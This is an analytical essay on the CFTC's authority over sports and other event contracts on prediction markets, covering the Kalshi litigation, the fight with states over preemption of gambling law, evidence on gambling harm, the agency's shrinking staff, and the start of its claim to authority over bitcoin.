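Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over futures trading in 1974 because it wanted one national set of rules, having concluded that separate state regulations were holding back the commodity markets. The CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) quotes a senator's explanation that the drafters had cut some limiting words "to assure that Federal preemption is complete". Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress plainly meant to displace state rules on futures, but the CFTC and the states are now fighting in court over whether it also displaced state gambling law.

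For the next 26 years, an exchange needed the commission's approval for each new futures contract and had to show that trading in it would not be "contrary to the public interest". According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), the CFTC took this to require an economic purpose, meaning that traders were likely to use the contract "on more than an occasional basis" to protect themselves against price changes or to set prices in ordinary business. Wheat futures easily met this test because farmers and bakers used them for both purposes, but a contract on the Super Bowl winner would probably have failed it.

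The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 ended the requirement that exchanges justify a new contract and get approval for it. Since then an exchange has been able to certify that a contract complies with the law and start trading it without any action by the CFTC, which must find a reason if it wants to stop the contract. This procedure is known as self-certification.

Event contracts already existed by then. In the 1990s exchanges listed contracts on insured property losses in a region, the number of bankruptcies, crop yields and temperatures. Each had an obvious customer who stood to lose money from the event, such as an insurer, a lender, a farmer or a power company. In 2004 the CFTC registered its first prediction market, HedgeStreet, as a designated contract market, the kind of exchange that may sell derivatives to the general public. (A prediction market is an exchange that specialises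 in event contracts.)

In 2010 the CFTC approved contracts on films' box-office receipts, and Congress promptly overruled it. The definition of "commodity" now has two exceptions, onions and box-office receipts. The CFTC argues that these exceptions show Congress can exclude something when it wants to, and that courts should not add others.

### The special rule

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's response to the financial crisis, put most swaps under the CFTC. Banks had traded these contracts privately in enormous amounts. The Act defined swaps broadly, and one part of the definition covers any contract that provides for a payment depending on whether an event happens, so long as the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A bank that buys protection against a company's default has a contract of this kind. Arguably, so does anyone who bets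 on an event that matters to somebody's business, which includes most events.

The same Act contained a provision on event contracts, now known as the special rule. It says that the CFTC "may determine" that an event contract is contrary to the public interest if the contract involves any of the following:

- activity that is unlawful under federal or state law
- terrorism
- assassination
- war
- gaming
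- similar activity that the CFTC adds by rule

Once the commission has made that determination, no exchange may list the contract.

Very little in the record explains what Congress meant by "gaming". InGame, a news site that covers the gambling industry, quotes an expert on CFTC regulation who calls what there is "one sliver of legislative history". During the debate, Senators Blanche Lincoln and Dianne Feinstein discussed the special rule, and the Kentucky Derby, the Super Bowl and the Masters golf tournament came up. The states say this shows that Congress meant to ban sports contracts. The words "may determine" suggest instead that Congress left the decision to the CFTC. Either way, it's hard to conclude from the senators' discussion that "gaming" leaves out sport. Lincoln later became a lobbyist for Kalshi, the exchange that has done most to sell sports contracts.

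The CFTC implemented the special rule through Rule 40.11, which it adopted in 2011. The rule's text is stricter than the statute because it prohibits exchanges from listing contracts that involve, relate to or reference the named activities, whether or not the commission has found a particular contract contrary to the public interest. Commenters had asked the agency to define "gaming". It agreed that the word needed clarifying, but said that it was "not susceptible to easy definition" and postponed defining it.

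### Elections, football and the Kalshi case

The CFTC first used its new power in 2012, when it refused to let the North American Derivatives Exchange (Nadex), formerly HedgeStreet, list contracts on election results.

In 2020 an exchange called ErisX certified contracts on National Football League games that covered the three standard bets: the winner, the margin of victory and the total points scored. The CFTC opened a review, and its staff drafted an order finding that the contracts involved gaming and were contrary to the public interest. The draft order is the closest the CFTC has come to barring football contracts, but ErisX withdrew the contracts in 2021 before the commissioners voted.

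Kalshi then certified contracts on which party would control each house of Congress, and in 2023 the commission barred them. Because an election is not a game, the commission had to explain how these contracts "involved" gaming. It decided that a contract can involve an activity if trading the contract amounts to that activity. It reasoned that buyers were gaming because they staked something of value on the outcome of an election, and that the trading also involved unlawful activity because many states prohibit betting on elections. The commission then revived a form of the old economic-purpose test, found that the contracts were of little use for hedging or pricing, and raised concerns about the integrity of elections.

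Kalshi sued, and in 2024 a federal district court in Washington ruled in its favor, holding that the special rule applies based on the event underlying a contract. Kalshi's contracts involved "elections, politics, Congress, and party control", none of which the rule mentions. The CFTC's theory would also have been hard to limit, because if staking money on an uncertain event is itself gaming, a farmer's contract on crop yields may be gaming too.

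The CFTC lost its power over election contracts in this defeat, but the judge's reasoning left its power over football contracts intact, even though people often treat the ruling as what opened the way for sports betting. The event underlying a football contract is a game, so on the court's reading the contract involves gaming more plainly than an election contract does. While the case was under way, the CFTC had also proposed a rule that would have defined gaming to include elections and banned all gaming contracts outright.

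The CFTC's leadership changed. In January 2025 the agency opened a review of two sports contracts from Crypto.com, which had bought Nadex. One paid out on which team won a championship, and the other on which town would host a celebration for the winner. The commission asked the exchange to suspend trading during the review, but the exchange refused and the commission did nothing further. Later in 2025 it dropped its appeal in the Kalshi case.

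In February 2026 the CFTC also withdrew the proposed ban, saying in its notice (Federal Register, 2026) that it wanted to reconsider the subject in light of litigation over its exclusive jurisdiction and the preemption of state gambling law. In the CFTC's press release, Michael Selig, the new chairman, called the proposal a "frolic into merit regulation". Merit regulation means a regulator deciding whether a product is worth having, as the FDA does with drugs. The criticism is legally odd, since the special rule directs the CFTC to consider whether certain contracts are contrary to the public interest, which is difficult to do without some view of their merits.

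Exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025. Sports reportedly account for more than 85% of trading on Kalshi. The CFTC puts trading on its registered prediction markets at over $25 billion for all of 2025. LexBlog, a publisher of legal commentary, gives a figure above $25 billion for March 2026 alone, though the two counts may not cover the same exchanges. As the commission points out, this is still tiny beside a futures market with a notional value of about $31 trillion. But notional value, the face value of everything the contracts refer to, is a poor measure of how many people a market affects.

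### One bet, two legal descriptions

Suppose an exchange lists a contract on whether the Bears will win on Sunday. A "yes" share pays $1 if they win and nothing if they don't, and it trades at $0.60. Ann buys 100 "yes" shares for $60, and Ben buys 100 "no" shares for $40. The exchange's clearing house holds the $100 and pays it to the winner after the game, so Ann either gains $40 or loses $60. Ignoring fees, she breaks even on average if the Bears have a 60% chance of winning, which is why people read the price as the market's estimate of the probability.

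Ann could have placed much the same bet with a sportsbook, a state-licensed bookmaker. At American odds of −150, which mean risking $150 to win $100, her $60 would also win $40 or lose $60.

Ann's contract arguably meets the definition of a swap. It provides for a payment that depends on whether an event happens, and the event could have economic consequences, because a winning team fills bars and hotels. Someone might also use the contract as insurance. A bar owner who expects an extra $1,000 in sales if the Bears win could buy 1,000 "no" shares for $400. She would end up $600 ahead whether the $1,000 came from sales after a win or from the shares after a loss. The contract would remove her risk, just as a wheat future removes a farmer's.

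Ann's contract can be called a wager because she doesn't own a bar and so has no business to hedge. She has put money on a football game because she thinks the Bears will win or because it makes the game more fun to watch. The CFTC described this as gaming in 2023, when it was discussing elections. Some people no doubt hedge with sports contracts, but few of the accounts trading them can have belonged to bar owners. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) cites figures from the commission's latest rule showing that 1.55 million customer accounts traded about $6 billion of sports contracts in December 2025.

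The label matters a great deal to the company selling the bet. A sportsbook needs a licence in every state where it takes bets, while an exchange registers with the CFTC and sells in all fifty states, including Utah, which bans all gambling. States also tax sportsbooks heavily. New York, for example, takes 51% of what online sportsbooks win from their customers. An exchange that counts as a federal derivatives market avoids those taxes. Most states that allow sports betting set the minimum age at 21, but Kalshi launched its sports contracts for customers aged 18 and over. An 18-year-old in New York could therefore buy Ann's contract on an exchange but not place Ann's bet at a sportsbook.

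The swap argument doesn't depend on the exchange, so it would also cover sportsbook bets, a problem that much of the litigation comes back to. Ann's sportsbook bet is also a contract for a payment that depends on the same event, with the same consequences for bars and hotels. If her exchange contract is a swap for that reason, the sportsbook bet should be one too. Federal law lets ordinary people trade swaps only on a CFTC-registered exchange, with exceptions for parties such as banks and major corporations. If sportsbook bets are swaps, then Dodd-Frank, without anyone noticing, made every sportsbook in the country illegal in 2010.

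New Jersey offered a narrower reading in its August 2025 brief against Kalshi, arguing that the relevant parts of the definition all concern financial instruments or measures. On this reading, a contract on the price of Super Bowl tickets might be a swap, but a contract on who wins the game is not. Kalshi had pointed out that the special rule must assume that some gaming contracts are swaps, or it would have nothing to forbid. New Jersey replied that the ticket-price contract is a swap that involves gaming, so the rule would still have contracts to forbid. This ingenious reading solves the sportsbook problem, but it also means that Congress wrote a rule about gaming mainly to deal with ticket prices, which doesn't fit well with the two senators' discussion of the Super Bowl.

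### The states fight back

State gambling regulators began ordering exchanges to stop selling sports contracts, and the exchanges asked federal courts to block the orders. They argued that federal law preempts state gambling law here because Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps and futures on registered exchanges, and sports contracts are swaps on such an exchange. By their reasoning, a state can no more apply its gambling law to sports contracts than to Treasury bill futures.

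The commission took the exchanges' side. In February 2026 it filed a brief supporting Crypto.com against Nevada in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It also went to court against states directly. *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection With the Special Rule*, a memorandum by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, lists the commission's preemption cases up to June 2026, which involved authorities in Arizona, Connecticut, Illinois, Minnesota, New Mexico, New York, Rhode Island and Wisconsin.

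Kalshi won in the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. The judges relied on the purpose of the 1974 law, writing that Congress had created the CFTC to "do away with the patchwork of state regulations" and to bring trading on registered exchanges under one authority. If each state could ban a contract that a federal exchange had lawfully listed, the patchwork would return. This is a good argument about futures, but it is less convincing about betting, where states differ deliberately. Utah and Nevada, for example, have opposite gambling laws because their voters disagree about gambling.

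The Ninth Circuit ruled for Nevada in August 2026. At the hearing, InGame reported, Judge Ryan Nelson could not see why the law should treat sports contracts differently from contracts on casino games, when both are traditional forms of gambling. If the exchanges said that a contract on a roulette wheel would also be a swap, they were claiming that a company could run a casino in any state by registering with the CFTC. Otherwise, they had to distinguish roulette from football using a definition of "swap" that mentions neither.

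Rule 40.11 also supported Nevada's case. In October 2025 a federal trial judge in Nevada, ruling against Crypto.com, read the 2011 rule as a blanket bar on gaming contracts. On that reading, the exchange was seeking federal protection for a product that a federal rule prohibited. The CFTC had argued in court two years earlier that betting on Congress was gaming. To avoid the judge's conclusion, its lawyer now told the Ninth Circuit that sports contracts did not involve gaming, because the word meant casino-type games.

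A more general objection is that Congress did not set up the CFTC to regulate gambling. That's true, but Congress can give an agency authority over a subject the agency knows little about, and the judges must decide whether it did so here.

A federal appeals court ruling protects an exchange that sells a football contract in New Jersey, but the same contract faces state gambling law in Nevada. Arizona's attorney general brought criminal charges against Kalshi in March 2026. New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to review its loss. The Court often takes cases when appeals courts disagree about a federal statute, and this disagreement is unusually inconvenient because exclusive jurisdiction was meant to give the country one rule.

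### The October 2026 proposal

On 9 October 2026 the CFTC tried to strengthen its position by writing it into regulations. VitalLaw (2026), a legal news service, describes two documents the agency issued that day. One is a rule, effective on publication, that excludes casino games and sportsbook bets from the definition of a swap. The other is a proposal, open for public comment, that would include certain event contracts in the definition, among them contracts on sports, politics, culture and the weather.

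The exclusion is a reply to the argument that the swap definition would swallow every sportsbook. The commission says that many courts and states are working from an "erroneous premise" when they assume that if event contracts are swaps, bets must be too. It gives several reasons for separating them:

- A sportsbook customer bets against the house at a price the house sets, whereas traders on an exchange set the price among themselves.
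- Gamblers do not usually trade their bets, and no clearing house stands between the two sides to guarantee payment.
- Congress gave no sign in 2010 that it meant to include gambling, and states and tribes have long regulated it.
- Nobody in the derivatives business thinks of a sportsbook bet as a swap.

The differences in trading are real, but customers may not notice them much. Ann can sell her "yes" shares at half-time if the price rises to $0.80, and take $20 without waiting for the result, but sportsbooks also commonly offer to buy back a bet during a game. The reasons about Congress and the derivatives business are weaker, because a state could say the same about football contracts, which nobody in the derivatives business thought of as swaps in 2010 either.

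The resulting test depends mainly on the seller, including whether a state or tribal gaming authority supervises the company and regulates what it sells as gaming, and whether the company offers the transaction on an organised exchange. VitalLaw observes that the rule does not examine the economic reality of the transaction. The CFTC used a similar test in 2012 to keep insurance, which also pays when an event happens, out of the swap definition. But insurers could not easily escape state supervision by registering with the CFTC. For sports, Ann's $60 is a gambling stake if the company she gives it to has a gaming licence and a derivatives trade if the company has registered as an exchange, so the company largely chooses its regulator.

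Selig told Front Office Sports (2026) that "you can structure a derivatives contract on virtually anything", which brings it within the CFTC's reach. He added that the commission might set different rules for products that look more like a casino's, or not allow them.

The comment period on the swap proposal ended on 18 November. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Event Contract Swap Proposal Has No State Comments Yet*, found that neither Kalshi nor any state had filed a comment by 9 November, although interested parties often wait until the last few days. A final version would help the exchanges less than it might have a few years ago, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges will now decide what "swap" means.

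### The December 2026 rule

While the definition of a swap remained in dispute, the CFTC approved a separate final rule on which event contracts an exchange may list. It had proposed the rule in June and approved it on 4 December 2026, a day after proposing limits on how prediction markets advertise to ordinary customers. The rule amends Rule 40.11, replacing the flat prohibition of 2011 with a two-step review. Gayed reports that it will take effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

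The CFTC first asks whether a contract involves one of the activities in the special rule. A contract involves an activity only if something that happens within that activity decides who gets paid. This is the reading that Kalshi used to defeat the commission in 2024. The June proposal also defined "gaming", which the agency had put off doing for fifteen years. Gaming is an activity with rules that people typically take part in for recreation or to entertain others, and that produces measurable results depending on the participants' luck, skill or athletic ability. Football fits this definition, but elections and film awards do not. InGame noted that this reversed what the commission's lawyer had told the Ninth Circuit, though in practice it allows nearly all the same contracts.

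If a contract does involve gaming, the CFTC then asks whether it is contrary to the public interest. Under the proposal, being based on a sports result counts in a contract's favour, because the price may give people useful information. It also helps if the sport has a governing body, published rules and staff who investigate cheating, and if the exchange and the league have agreed to share information. The table applies the June proposal to some examples.

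| The contract pays if... | Does it involve gaming? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| a professional team wins its game | Yes | Allowed |
| a named player gets injured | Yes | Barred |
| the next pitch is a strike | Yes | Barred |
| a referee makes a particular decision | Yes | Barred |
| a fight breaks out on the field | Yes | Barred |
| a high-school team wins its game | Yes | Barred |
| a roulette wheel stops on red | Yes | Barred |
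| a party wins the House | No | Allowed, with no public-interest review for gaming |

"Barred" is only a prediction, because the CFTC must review a contract, explain its concerns in writing and let the exchange respond before it can bar the contract. Exchanges can still certify their own contracts, so a doubtful one may trade until the commission acts. As of June 2026, the commission had not opened any reviews under its current leadership.

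In the barred contracts, one person could fix the result or know it early. A pitcher can throw one bad pitch without losing the game, and a team doctor knows about an injury before the public does. This is a sensible place to draw the line, and a regulator with fifty years' experience dealing with market manipulation is well qualified to draw it.

The public-interest test is much looser than the one the CFTC applied to Kalshi in 2023. A contract no longer has to be useful for hedging or pricing. It may be enough for the contract to yield "economically useful or otherwise meaningful information", and the commission suggests that prices on a team's prospects could help nearby hotels and restaurants plan. Almost any contract on an uncertain event would pass, though roulette fails, presumably because its odds are already known and a price would add no information.

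The new rule may also help the exchanges against the states. Once Rule 40.11 no longer contains the flat ban, Nevada can no longer argue that federal regulations forbid the contracts that the exchanges want federal law to protect. The states can still argue that a bet on a game is not a swap, and cite what the senators said in 2010.

The proposal's general reasons for barring a contract are manipulation, unclear terms for deciding who won, insider trading, and an exchange's inability to police its own market. None concerns how much money customers lose.

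## Can the CFTC deal with the harms of gambling?

Match-fixing and insider betting are forms of cheating, which futures regulators have spent decades learning to catch. But addiction, debt and under-age betting hurt people even when a market works as it should, so the CFTC could police cheating well and still miss most of the harm.

### How much harm does betting do?

In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had kept most states from allowing sports betting, and 38 states and the District of Columbia now permit some form of it. Americans bet almost $150 billion with legal sportsbooks in 2024, and the sportsbooks kept $13.7 billion, or about nine cents of every dollar.

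These figures, and many of those below, come from two letters opposing the CFTC's plans. The Ohio Attorney General (2026) sent one in April with 39 other states and the District of Columbia, and another (Ohio Attorney General, 2026) in July, backed by 44 states. The states picked studies that supported their case, and some are much better than others.

On addiction, the states cite a *Lancet Public Health* commission, which estimated in 2024 that 8.9% of adults and 16.3% of adolescents who bet on sport could have a gambling disorder, a condition psychiatric manuals list alongside drug and alcohol disorders. These are international estimates for people who bet, so they don't show how many Americans are addicted. The commission was particularly worried about betting during a game, because it is fast and continuous. An exchange customer can also trade in and out of a football contract until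 the final whistle.

*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker and colleagues, 2024), which both letters cite, has the best evidence on debt. It uses household transaction records to compare families in states that legalised online betting at different times. Families in states that had not yet legalised it show roughly what would have happened without legalisation. After legalisation, households put less money into brokerage accounts, ran up credit card balances and overdrew their bank accounts more often. The damage was worst among households that were already short of money. The letters also say that sports bettors are more than twice as likely as other people to have overdrawn an account. That comparison is weaker, since people who are careless with money may be more likely to bet.

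The states report that the share of at-risk and problem gamblers in Ohio nearly quadrupled in a decade, but that figure comes from a 2022 survey, so legal sports betting, which began there in 2023, can't have caused the rise. Calls to Ohio's gambling helpline rose by 55% in 2023. The timing is consistent with an effect of legal betting, although betting adverts carry helpline numbers, so some callers may simply have learned that help existed. In New Jersey, a Rutgers University survey found that nearly one in five people aged 18 to 24 were at high risk of a gambling problem.

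Research on prediction-market customers is new and mostly measures who makes money. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal found that 0.1% of accounts on Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, took 67% of the profits. More than 70% of users lost money, and the least successful tenth lost an average of $4,000 each. Kalshi acknowledges having 2.9 unprofitable users for every profitable one, which means that about 74% lose. None of these figures measures addiction or debt, but they do show that amateurs are mostly paying professionals. An exchange earns fees and doesn't need its customers to lose, but its income grows with the amount they trade.

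These customers are also young. A Citizens Bank report found that almost a quarter of Kalshi's users were under 25, against 7% at sportsbooks that follow state rules. Part of that gap comes from the states' higher age limits.

Nobody knows how common match-fixing is, since a successful fix goes unnoticed. In October 2025 federal prosecutors brought charges over gambling schemes that allegedly involved dozens of people, including current and former NBA players. Earlier that year a baseball pitcher was investigated for allegedly manipulating his pitches so that bets on them would win. The states cite such cases as reasons to keep their authority over gambling, although the cases happened under that authority.

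### What a state can do that the CFTC can't

Suppose that Ann, who bought the Bears shares, lives in Ohio, is staking $600 a week and wants to stop. She can put her name on the state's voluntary exclusion list, and every licensed sportsbook must then make commercially reasonable efforts to turn her away. She can still open an account with an exchange, because no federal rule requires the exchange to check Ohio's list.

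The CFTC's main rules for exchanges are the "core principles", which an exchange must meet to stay registered. One of them, as the CFTC described it in 2024, requires exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. The table compares these tools with those the states describe in their letters.

| Purpose | State gaming regulators | The CFTC |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sellers | Nevada investigates an applicant's criminal record, associations and financing | Registers exchanges that can meet the core principles |
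| Minimum age | 21 in New Jersey, New York, Nevada and Ohio | The June 2026 proposal set no age limit, and Kalshi accepts customers at 18 |
| Self-exclusion | Ohio and Tennessee run lists that sellers must enforce | No list |
| Limiting losses | Nevada makes sellers offer deposit limits | No required limit, though customers pay for a contract in full |
| Advertising | New York bans promotion on college campuses | Proposed marketing rules in December 2026 |
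| Treatment | States tax betting and can spend the money on treatment | No tax and no treatment fund |
| Cheating | New Jersey bars players, coaches and referees from betting, and sellers must report suspicious bets | Exchanges must monitor trading, and the commission can sue cheats anywhere in the country |

Kalshi has let customers take trading breaks and cap their deposits since 2025, so the states' April letter goes too far in saying that prediction markets offer none of the protections that state law requires. But Kalshi offers these tools voluntarily and can withdraw them or make them hard to find.

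Licensing probably matters more than its place in the table suggests. In New Jersey, only a casino or racetrack can get a sports betting licence, and the applicant has to prove its good character and financial stability before it takes bets. It already holds a valuable licence that it could lose by mistreating customers. A company that only runs an exchange has less to lose, and the CFTC has no comparable test of whether the company's owners are fit to sell gambling.

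The CFTC compares well with state regulators at detecting cheating. State regulators see only the bets placed within their borders, while an exchange records all its trades from every state in one place, with the time and account. Someone trading on private news of a quarterback's injury would find it harder to hide on an exchange than across a dozen sportsbooks in different states.

The same record would also show Ann's problem, through her growing stakes, her deposits after each loss and the hours at which she trades. But market surveillance is designed to find accounts that win suspiciously, and Ann's account loses. Helping her would take staff who can recognize compulsive betting and a rule on what the exchange must do when they find it.

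The CFTC has a legal standard that could cover Ann. The special rule lets it bar a gaming contract that is "contrary to the public interest", and the states argue in their July letter that for these contracts the test should include addiction and teenage gambling. The toy bureau in the invented example could act only on physical injury, whereas the CFTC has a broad standard and reads it narrowly. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, argues that industry-friendly regulators are misapplying the Act to restrict themselves. The power is crude, though. The commission can ban the football contract for everybody, including the bar owner with a real risk to insure, but the special rule contains no power to set an age limit or make an exchange turn Ann away.

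### From "not a gaming regulator" to the only one

The commission used to agree with the states about most of this. In the ban it proposed in June 2024, it wrote that state regulators with particular expertise oversee gambling in the United States. It then wrote, "The Commission is not a gaming regulator," a sentence quoted against Kalshi in a court brief reprinted in the *2026 Membership Book* (2026). It added that it had neither the "statutory mandate" nor the "specialized experience" for the subject, and that its rules contained nothing aimed at the risks particular to gambling. The proposal also listed drawing the agency outside its "primary regulatory remit" among the reasons for finding a contract contrary to the public interest.

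Agency staff were still cautious in September 2025, when exchanges had been selling sports contracts for months. They reminded the exchanges that the CFTC had never taken official action to approve those contracts, and told them to prepare for the possibility that state law would end them. Five months later Selig, the new chairman, announced that the contracts were the CFTC's alone. The June 2026 proposal put it in legal terms, stating that "state laws are preempted by the CEA as applied to event contracts" on registered exchanges. (The CEA is the Commodity Exchange Act.)

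Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC when Congress passed Dodd-Frank, says he "never once ever heard" a member of Congress or their staff suggest that the agency would oversee sports betting.

The CFTC's 2024 and 2026 positions are less contradictory than they look, because it did not offer to regulate gambling in either year. In 2024 it said it had no expertise in gambling and so wanted to keep it off its exchanges. In 2026 it says that sports contracts are derivatives, so it doesn't need that expertise. The change still matters a lot to customers. The 2024 proposal would have left sports bets to regulators with exclusion lists, while the 2026 position would stop those regulators from applying the lists to sports contracts.

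### A smaller agency with more to watch

The CFTC would need staff to learn about the harms of gambling, but its workforce has shrunk. Its full-time staff fell from 708 at the end of the 2024 fiscal year to 556 a year later, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers seek to boost CFTC budget to take on crypto oversight* (2026). By February 2026 it had 535, its smallest workforce in 15 years, according to Blockport's *CFTC Staffing Falls 24% as Insider Risks Rise*. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, has more than 4,000.

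The CFTC's leadership has shrunk as well. Congress gave it five commissioners so that members of both parties would argue over its decisions. After resignations in 2025, the acting chairman, Caroline Pham, was the only commissioner left by September, and Selig replaced her in December. Four seats were still vacant in June 2026, according to Traders Union's *CFTC regulation of prediction markets draws scrutiny as Atkins backs Selig*. A sole commissioner can reverse policy quickly, with no colleague to write a dissent that might point out what a rule misses.

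The deepest cuts were in enforcement. The Chicago office had about 20 enforcement lawyers, the agency's experts on manipulation at CME, the largest US futures exchange, and it now has none. *CFTC Wants to Regulate Prediction Markets. Is it Up to the Task?* (2026), an article in the trade publication Risk.net, quotes Christina McGlosson, a former acting director of the agency's whistleblower office, asking whether CME will now have to enforce the rules against manipulation by itself. Another former official told Risk.net that insider trading investigations alone take a huge amount of work and that the agency doesn't have enough people to police prediction markets. Liz Davis, a former CFTC enforcement lawyer, compared writing rules for crypto and prediction markets to the rulemaking that followed Dodd-Frank.

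The agency has also brought fewer cases. A July 2026 letter to Congress's auditors, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites a Reuters count of 58 enforcement actions in the 2024 fiscal year and 11 in the twelve months after the change of administration. The money recovered fell from more than $17.1 billion to less than $1 billion, but most of the 2024 total came from the collapsed crypto exchange FTX. The number of cases is a better measure of the change, though a new administration may bring fewer cases by choice as well as for lack of staff.

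Selig disputes all this. He told a House committee that reports of an under-resourced agency were "fake news" and that his budget would leave it "adequately staffed", as FedScoop reported. For the 2027 fiscal year he asked Congress for $410 million and 650 staff. FIA (2026) published a defence of the request by a former head of the agency, who recalled running it in 2007 with 437 people and $97 million. That is a reasonable point about money, but in 2007 the commission did not have to oversee swaps or 1.5 million customer accounts trading sports contracts.

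The budget request would raise total funding by 12.3%, but Digital Today reports that enforcement staff would fall to 108, from 140 in 2025. Selig expects software to make up some of the difference, and the request includes an extra $11 million for the division that handles data. Automated surveillance may well suit exchanges, where every trade leaves a record, but the agency still needs staff to interview witnesses, such as a team doctor, and take cases to court.

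Selig hired a suitable person for that work when he put David Miller in charge of enforcement in March 2026. Miller used to prosecute insider trading in New York, and has said that his division should actively police the derivatives markets for it. A former securities enforcement lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *CFTC’s Ex-Leaders Doubt It Can Juggle Crypto, Prediction Markets* thinks that whether he can do so will depend on resources.

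The administration has asked Congress to let the CFTC charge fees beyond those for registration. According to Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026), lawmakers have not accepted this idea in the past. Until they do, a prediction market can grow tenfold without adding to the CFTC's budget. The FDA's tobacco centre had the same problem as e-cigarette sales grew.

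### The proposal of 3 December 2026

The CFTC's most direct response to the criticism is a proposal to protect ordinary customers, which it published the day before it approved its event-contract rule. The proposal addresses a technical but important problem.

A person who buys wheat futures normally goes through a broker, which the law calls a futures commission merchant. The broker checks who the customer is, keeps the customer's money separate from its own and is responsible for misleading sales talk. Most of the CFTC's customer protections are duties on brokers. Prediction markets often let a customer deal directly with the exchange's clearing house instead, so the rules written for brokers don't apply to anyone the customer deals with.

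Pham had complained about this for years and proposed a registration scheme for such clearing houses in 2023. In December 2025 agency staff asked for comments on the gap. Their paper, CFTC (2025), listed protection of customer funds and bans on abusive selling among the duties that nobody was performing. InGame reported that the National Futures Association, the self-regulatory body that brokers must join, wanted new rules, while Kalshi preferred the status quo.

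CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026) describes three parts to the result:

- new requirements for clearing houses that deal directly with customers
- marketing rules for exchanges and clearing houses, with standards for the incentives they offer, such as sign-up bonuses
- stronger safeguards for the property that clearing houses hold.

The proposed rules would also make exchanges liable for marketing by third parties and require a registered broker to take part when retail customers clear directly (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Incentive Rules for Exchanges*). This liability matters because betting companies pay influencers and websites to bring in customers. An exchange could no longer escape liability by blaming an influencer who, for example, told a student that a bet was free money.

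With this proposal, the CFTC seems to be applying what it already knows about brokers to companies that have operated without them. There is little evidence that it is learning about gambling, although a gambling regulator would also worry about sign-up bonuses and influencers. Selig attributed the proposal to the growth of small-sized contracts, including "minis" (cut-down versions of ordinary futures), and the CFTC's announcement did not mention prediction markets. Pham's 2023 scheme came well before anyone sold football contracts.

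CFTC oversight should make customers less likely to lose deposits if a clearing house fails, and less likely to believe a false promise. But futures law mainly restricts misleading advertising, while gaming regulators also restrict truthful advertising. New York, for example, restricts betting posters on college campuses even if they are accurate.

CoinLab's outline of the proposal contains no minimum age of 21, no exclusion list and no money for treatment. Ann understood her contracts well, and none of the proposal's three parts would have made her exchange notice that she was in trouble. The commission is taking comments for 60 days and could add some of this, but it would first have to decide that heavy losses on an honest market are its responsibility.

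### Does a national market need a national regulator?

The CFTC's main reply is that state regulation would split a single national market into fifty. In its June proposal, the agency argues that derivatives need nationally uniform rules on listing, trading, clearing and enforcement, and points out that states tried for decades to apply gambling laws to ordinary futures. An exchange matches people who disagree, and its prices are better when more of them take part. If Nevada could forbid a contract and New Jersey could rewrite its terms, Ann might find nobody to take the other side of her trade.

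This is a good argument for national control over the contract, but most of the states' tools apply to the customer. An exchange can run one national market in the Bears game and still refuse an 18-year-old in Ohio, just as an online wine shop can have one stock list and different delivery rules for each state. Sportsbooks already check where customers are before taking a bet. The CFTC would lose little uniformity by letting states set minimum ages and keep exclusion lists, unless a state used those powers to shut the exchange out.

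A federal regulator could also do some of this better. Ohio's list doesn't cover Ann in the next state, but a national list would, and so would a deposit limit that applied to all her accounts. The case for a single regulator would be strongest if it used its national reach to protect people in this way, but the CFTC hasn't proposed to do so.

The commission's defenders can also say that the states aren't neutral, because they earn money from betting. The July letter itself says that most states that allow gambling rely on the revenue. An exchange that pays no state tax takes customers from sportsbooks that do. New York takes half of what its sportsbooks win, which explains part of its position. But by the July letter's count, eleven states still forbid sports betting, and nine of those, including Utah, Alabama and Hawaii, signed the April letter even though they have no sportsbook tax revenue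 to protect.

A harder objection for the states is that Baker and colleagues measured the debts of people betting under state supervision. Households ran up credit card balances despite the states' licences, age limits and helplines. The letters say states have regulated gambling for more than a century, but for most of that time they did so by banning it, as almost every state except Nevada did with sports betting. Most have supervised phone betting for less than eight years.

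The states may not be very good at reducing gambling harm either. Nobody has compared problem gambling in states with strict and lax rules well enough to say which tools work, and exclusion lists help only people who have already recognised their problem. The case for state regulation is more that states have staff, exclusion lists and powers aimed at the harm, and a reason to improve them when calls to their helplines rise. The CFTC has no gambling helpline, so it would be slower to notice if the harm was growing.

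## What authority does the CFTC have over crypto, and did it fit the harm?

The CFTC knew little about gambling harm, but it had long experience with the most common problem for cryptocurrency buyers, companies losing the money they hold for customers. A cryptocurrency is a digital token whose owners are listed on a blockchain, a record kept by many computers rather than by a bank. Futures regulators had required brokers to keep customers' money separate from their own long before bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, appeared in 2009. But the CFTC had no power to require this separation for most crypto trading.

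### How bitcoin became a commodity

In 2014 a San Francisco company called Coinflip ran a website, Derivabit, where about 400 users could trade options on bitcoin, which are rights to buy or sell it later at a set price. Coinflip had not registered with the CFTC, and in September 2015 the commission ordered it to stop. The commission could do so only if bitcoin was a commodity. In one paragraph of the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)*, the commissioners concluded that it was, relying on the catch-all at the end of the legal definition of a commodity, which covers any service, right or interest on which people trade futures "presently or in the future".

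Read literally, those words make anything a commodity if someone may one day sell futures on it. No American exchange listed bitcoin futures in 2015. Coinflip settled without admitting or denying the CFTC's findings, so nobody argued against its interpretation.

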